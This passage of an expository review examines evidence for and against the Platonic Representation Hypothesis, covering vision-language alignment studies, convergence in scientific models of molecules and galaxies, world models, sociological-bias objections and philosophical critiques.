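Two papers from October 2025, both co-authored by Isola, argue that models have more in common than a single caption reveals.

In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave captions to Qwen3 language models, which were trained only on text, and asked them to imagine seeing what each caption described. The models wrote continuations of 128 tokens (words or parts of words), and the researchers averaged each model's internal vectors over its continuation. Writing a continuation raised alignment with DINOv2, an image model, even without the instruction to "see". Adding that instruction raised it further and lowered alignment with an audio model, while an instruction to "hear" did the reverse. The instructions had stronger effects on larger models.

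One caption named *nasi goreng Pattaya*, a Thai dish of fried rice in an omelette. Without the instruction, the model wrote about where people eat it, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a species of lizard and a cultural centre. With the instruction, it described rice, egg and shrimp, and the neighbours were other plates of food.

The model's alignment might have risen simply because it used more visual words, so Wang and colleagues ran two controls. Alignment fell when they removed the sensory words from the continuations. It also fell when they added ten random visual words to the captions, so the details had to fit the scene. The second result also makes it less likely that longer captions help merely by being long. The instruction had a small practical benefit, raising a Qwen3 model's score from 64.78 to 67.14 when it answered questions about pictures from captions alone.

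None of this avoids the cap, because the model received no new information about the picture and had to fill in details from general knowledge. In the world of apples and cars, a model that turned "apple" into "red apple" would be wrong half the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may encourage invented details. With a caption about a map of Mars, the "see" instruction led the model to mention Narnia and Dr. Seuss, and alignment dropped. Wang and colleagues do establish that a language model's representation of a caption is not fixed, and that the usual way of extracting it underestimates how closely it can match a vision model.

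In *Better Together*, Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues (2025) tested the original paper's prediction that text should help to train a vision model even when no sentence is matched to any image. Their theory divides the world into factors that affect both modalities, only images, or only text. They prove, for a linear model, that unmatched text makes estimates of the shared factors more precise. If the images contain no information about some shared factor, adding a sentence can help more than adding another image. The theory thus assumes that the two modalities carry different information, as the objection holds, and its results concern the part they share.

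In the experiments, images and text passed through the same trainable layers. Adding text raised average accuracy on nine image-recognition tests from 45.5% to 51.4% with one labelled image per class, and from 81.5% to 84.0% with full training, although in the latter case accuracy fell slightly on one test. Text on unrelated subjects didn't help. Using a dataset of pet photographs, Gupta and colleagues estimated that one image was as useful as about 228 words with CLIP, and about 1,034 words with DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, which had never been trained together.

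The sentences and images in these tests were "unmatched" only as individual examples. They covered the same classes and carried the same labels, so the labels showed which texts were about beagles, even if not which beagle. In separate tests without labels during this training, the gains were smaller, between 0.4 and 3.6 percentage points. The results are good evidence that images and text share structure that a vision model can use, but the rest of their structure could still differ greatly.

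### Missing information or different organisation

Koepke and colleagues argue that the remaining gap comes from how the models organise information. If missing detail were the obstacle, longer captions would close the gap, but lengthening them beyond 250 words does not. The language models' handling of "before" and "after" supports this argument, because the information was present but still arranged differently. The "see" instruction also supports it, because it changed a caption's neighbours without adding anything to the caption.

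The plateau is weaker evidence than it seems, because a 1,000-word description still omits most of the exact shades, textures and positions in a photograph, and its later words may largely repeat the earlier ones. Averaging a long text into one vector could also blur details that the model had captured. One of the group's own results fits the account poorly. If the disagreement were mainly about fine detail, it should be greatest among photographs of the same class. But image-text agreement on RSA reached 77 to 85% of the vision ceiling within classes, compared with 51 to 58% for the ordering as a whole.

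Both causes probably contribute to the gap, and how much each contributes depends on the captions. With brief captions like those from Wikipedia, missing information accounts for a substantial part of the gap. With long descriptions, different organisation seems to account for the larger part, though nobody has measured how much larger.

The answer affects how much of the hypothesis holds. The nuanced version predicts a gap when information is missing, but it also predicts that the gap will close once the inputs are rich enough and the models large enough. A difference in organisation that persisted under those conditions would therefore count against even the nuanced version.

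To test whether missing information explains why image and text models disagree, Koepke and colleagues propose turning an image into text, rebuilding the image from the text alone, and checking whether anything is lost. Writing out the value of every pixel would trivially allow a perfect reconstruction, but the text would lose everything that makes language useful. The informative case would be an ordinary description of under 1,000 words from which a system could recover the picture. If image and text models still disagreed about such pairs, missing information could not be the reason.

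## Specialised systems and the shared choices of AI researchers

Two models with complete information about the same events could still organise it differently if they were optimised for different tasks. Huh and colleagues therefore restrict their argument to systems optimised for many tasks.

### The argument from many tasks

Each task that a model has to perform rules out some representations. A network that only distinguishes day from night can ignore shapes, but a network that must also count pedestrians cannot. Let R₁ be the set of representations good enough for task 1, R₂ the set good enough for task 2, and so on. A model that performs N tasks needs a representation that belongs to all N sets:

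R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ R_N

Adding a task never enlarges the set of representations that can serve every task, and usually shrinks it. Huh and colleagues treat each training example as a constraint of the same kind. They also point out that some training methods, such as predicting the next word of any text, combine many tasks in one.

A smaller set of possible representations can still contain very different ones, so even for general models the argument also relies on deep networks' tendency to find simple solutions.

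A narrow system faces few constraints, so many different representations are adequate and it can use whichever needs the fewest resources. Lane-keeping software, for instance, might rely on the contrast between paint and tarmac and represent little else about the road. Huh and colleagues accept that such shortcuts may be more efficient, and even necessary for further progress in some fields. They expect shortcuts to matter more if energy or computing power runs short, so convergence depends partly on there being enough of both for general-purpose models.

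The Platonic Representation Hypothesis draws its own evidence from 78 vision models, which it tested on 19 image-classification tasks. It counted a task as solved if a model reached at least 80% of the best score that any of the 78 achieved. It then compared which of 1,000 photographs of places each model represented as most similar to one another. Models that solved more tasks resembled one another more than weak models did. However, the experiment counted the tasks a model could solve, not the tasks it was trained on, so it doesn't show that training on many tasks makes models alike.

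A result with CLIP also fits the idea that specialising a model removes the pressure towards a general representation. CLIP aligned with language models more closely than the other vision models did, but its alignment fell after further training on ImageNet classification. However, some of CLIP's alignment probably came from the captions it had learned from, and any further training without captions might have weakened it. Fine-tuning a model that never learned from text, such as DINOv2, would be a cleaner test.

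### Molecules and materials

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models on molecules, materials and proteins. Some read a molecule as a string of characters, and others take the positions of its atoms. The two kinds aligned, in the best cases more closely than any image and text models in the 2024 paper. This is probably because the string almost determines the structure of the small, stable molecules tested, so both inputs carried nearly the same information.

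More than half of the 59 models predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms. As their predictions for materials improved, their representations moved closer to those of the best model. Although these systems are fairly narrow, the result may not extend the hypothesis beyond its stated limit, because they all do the same job and learned it from much the same data. According to the study's list, 30 of the 34 trained models that take atomic positions used at least one of the same three collections of materials. On familiar materials, two models with different designs and the same training data were more alike than two with the same design and different data.

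The pattern reversed when Edamadaka and colleagues gave the models large molecules unlike most of their training data. The models grouped according to their design, and almost all of them predicted badly while carrying nearly the same, incomplete information. High similarity between models is therefore not enough to show that they represent something correctly.

The MACE-OFF family of models is close to the kind of specialised system Huh and colleagues had in mind. It was trained only on small molecules and predicts their energies well, yet its representations have little in common with those of the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that it found a solution that works only locally, noting that a better-aligned model beats it on a more varied chemical benchmark. However, the other models may represent small molecules similarly partly because most of them were trained on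 materials.

### Galaxies

Astronomers can record the same object with different instruments. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) tested eleven model families on galaxy images from ground-based telescopes and the James Webb Space Telescope, and on spectra, which record how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength. They corrected their scores for chance. The neighbour score rose with model size in 60 of 96 comparisons, but CKA showed no significant trend. Models whose representations revealed more about a galaxy's distance, mass and star formation also had higher neighbour scores.

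Only two of the eleven families were specialists. AstroPTv2, which was trained only on galaxy images, followed the same trends as the general-purpose models. Specformer was trained on spectra and had never processed an image, yet image models aligned with it more closely when they encoded more physics. Both are specialised more in their data than in their task. AstroPTv2, for example, learns by predicting the next piece of an image, which is a fairly general task.

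The clearest exception was DINOv3, a family of general-purpose vision models whose smaller members are trained to imitate one large model. As these smaller models increased in size, they became more similar to that model and less similar to other developers' models. The neighbour score rose in 51 of 69 comparisons without DINOv3, but in only 9 of 27 within DINOv3. This suggests that what a model is trained to match can affect its similarity to other models more than its size does.

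Several of the same researchers later reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026), which examined every layer of 36 models. All 139 comparisons showed more agreement than chance somewhere in the network. But once the researchers accounted for vector width and model family, larger models were no more aligned than smaller ones, which conflicts with the earlier trend.

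They also tested whether the agreement was useful. They fitted a simple formula that predicts a galaxy's redshift, a measure of its distance, from a model's representation of one telescope's image, then applied it unchanged to the same model's representation of another telescope's image. The formula worked reasonably well on images from the telescope it was fitted to, with an average R² of 0.50. On images from the other telescope, R² was negative for all 31 models, meaning the predictions were worse than guessing the average redshift.

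This does not contradict the hypothesis as Huh and colleagues define it, but it does show that two representations can agree on which galaxies are alike and still not be interchangeable in scientific work. Rotating all the vectors leaves the kernel unchanged but can break a formula that depends on particular directions.

### Simulated robots

Huh and colleagues name robotics as the field that is not yet converging. The closest test so far uses simulation, which avoids slow, costly hardware. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict what a scene will look like after an action. The five settings included steering through a maze, pushing a block and moving a rope.

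Each network consisted of a frozen vision model and a trainable predictor. Li and colleagues changed the vision model and kept the predictor's design the same. Some of the vision models were transformers, which process an image as a set of patches that exchange information. Predictors attached to different vision transformers generally became more alike during training, but the predictor attached to a ResNet, an older design that scans an image with small filters, remained different from them. Training for longer didn't steadily increase the similarity.

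Li and colleagues also joined the first half of one predictor to the second half of another, using small trainable adapters. A combination of DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision transformers, succeeded in 90% of attempts at the maze. On a harder navigation task, it succeeded in 62%, compared with 90% and 86% for the two intact models. When the first half came from a predictor attached to MAE, which performed worse on the harder task, success on that task fell to 2% or less.

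These predictors are narrow, since each learned a single environment. But Li and colleagues compared only predictors with the same environment, objective and design, so the experiment doesn't test whether a system that solves mazes and one that moves rope learn similar representations.

None of these studies tests the example that Huh and colleagues give, a protein predictor and a lane-keeping system. Such a test would be hard to set up because every alignment score needs either inputs that both models can process or pairs of corresponding inputs, and nobody knows how to pair proteins with roads. The studies show that specialised models can converge when they share a task, data or a design, which is a weaker result than convergence between specialists in general.

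### Similar models from similar makers

That overlap raises the objection that sociological bias could instead explain the similarity between models, even among the general-purpose ones that the hypothesis covers.

The hardware part of the objection goes back to Sara Hooker, who in 2021 described a "hardware lottery" in which an idea may win because it fits the available computers, whatever its other merits. Designs that might have represented the world differently may then never become large enough to compare. Trying to imitate people could limit the range of designs in a similar way, if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

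The 78 vision models are open to this objection. All are ResNets or vision transformers. One has random weights, and the other 77 learned by a handful of methods. Sixty of those 77 are ResNets trained by contrastive learning. The training data varied much more, with dozens of collections of real and synthetic images, so the models did not all learn the quirks of one dataset. But models trained on synthetic images probably solve fewer tasks and also differ more from the rest. If so, the kind of data could explain part of the link between competence and similarity.

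Brains may be a better comparison, since no AI laboratory designed them. Huh and colleagues cite the resemblance between networks and brains as further evidence of convergence, and attribute it to the problems and data the two have in common. They also observe that engineers train networks on tasks that human vision evolved to perform, such as recognising and locating objects. If so, some of the resemblance results from the engineers' choice of tasks, which makes it weaker evidence that every capable system would develop the same representation.

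The choice of training images matters too. Raugel and Szafraniec (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained DINOv3 models from scratch and varied their size, the amount of training and the type of image. All three affected how closely the models resembled the brain. The largest models with the most training on images from a human point of view, rather than satellite or biological images, resembled it most.

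In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies of language and judged them broadly favourable to the hypothesis. One study compared trained networks with untrained ones of the same width and design, and found that the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. In another, models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter, matched brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. Neither result fits easily with the idea that scale keeps bringing models closer to a representation that brains share.

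### Separating the causes

To find out whether shared choices cause the similarity, researchers need to vary those choices separately. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) does part of this with 35 vision models that differ in architecture and training objective but have the same training data, so it can isolate the effects of architecture and objective but not the effect of data.

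A broader study, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and Pereira, 2026), broke down the similarities that 162 vision models assign to objects into a small number of dimensions and counted how often each dimension reappeared in other models. Differences in architecture, objective and training data did not explain which dimensions were universal. This counts against the simplest form of the sociological explanation, in which one popular design or dataset produces the similarity. But the universal dimensions were not explained by differences in size and performance either, which Huh and colleagues expect to drive convergence. The comparison also can't detect the effect of anything all 162 models share.

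In *On The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gyges finds it unlikely that shared hardware and shared human biases explain why neural networks are alike. A text model lines up with an image model trained without labels, even though nobody gave the image model any pairings of pictures with words.

The shuffling test of Gröger and colleagues strengthens this reply, because it reduces the agreement to chance level without changing the models or their hardware. The original agreement must therefore depend on the content of the pictures and captions. Shared designs could still influence which features of that content the models emphasise. Ramidi and Scharp warn that shared training objectives may give separate models a similar geometry, much as a ZIP archive gives different files a uniform format.

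People also shape training data that has no labels. Ramidi and Scharp point out that ordinary cameras record the band of light that human eyes detect, usually from the height of a human eye, and that image compression discards details people tend not to notice. Writers put words together because people experience the things they describe together. For example, "mountain" and "trail" appear in the same stories because people see mountains and trails on the same walks. An image model and a text model can therefore learn the same pattern from records that people made separately.

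On this account, the world still causes the pattern, but people choose which parts of the world to record. Galaxy spectra and simulated atomic energies are useful for testing this because they are much further from human perception than everyday photographs. The alignment between Specformer and the image models suggests that some common structure exists outside ordinary experience. However, people chose the instruments and the targets, and most of the image models had learned from everyday photographs.

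### Co-occurrence and reality

Philosophical critics object to the inference from shared structure to reality itself. *Reality and Practice*, a 2026 conference paper, accepts that models are converging and that kernels are a reasonable way to compare them. But a kernel contains only relations between inputs, and the mathematical argument ends at the PMI table, a record of which things occur together. The mathematics does not require ideal objects behind that table. The paper proposes an alternative, based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, in which categories are useful groupings held together by overlapping resemblances. On this account, vision and language match because people use them together in a physical world, so their common geometry reflects human practice at a given time and should change as that practice changes.

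*The Concept of Representation in ML* raises a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor described in 1987. Suppose a state inside a system becomes active when a dog is present, and also when a horse is present in poor light. Correlation alone can't settle whether the state represents "dog", and misrepresents the horse, or represents "dog, or horse in poor light". The question would remain open even if two models both contained this state and had identical kernels. The paper suggests looking at how the rest of the model uses the state, which alignment scores do not measure. A representation that guides successful behaviour has a function against which one can judge errors.

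Huh and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in a footnote. They note that some scholars read Plato's allegory as rejecting any true state of the world, and suggest that the joint distribution of the observations' indices could itself be the Platonic reality. Gyges reports that one of the four authors later said the name was not meant to "advocate wholesale, unelaborated Platonism". On this reading, *Reality and Practice* has little left to dispute, except that the headline implies more than the footnote does.

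The weaker reading also changes what counts as sociological bias. If "reality" means the distribution of the observations that people have recorded, then people's selection of those observations is part of what the models are supposed to learn, and is no longer a rival explanation to the hypothesis. However, the hypothesis then doesn't cover a learner with different senses or different records. Shared architectures, training methods and hardware remain rival explanations on either reading, because they are part of how the models are built and trained rather than part of the observations.
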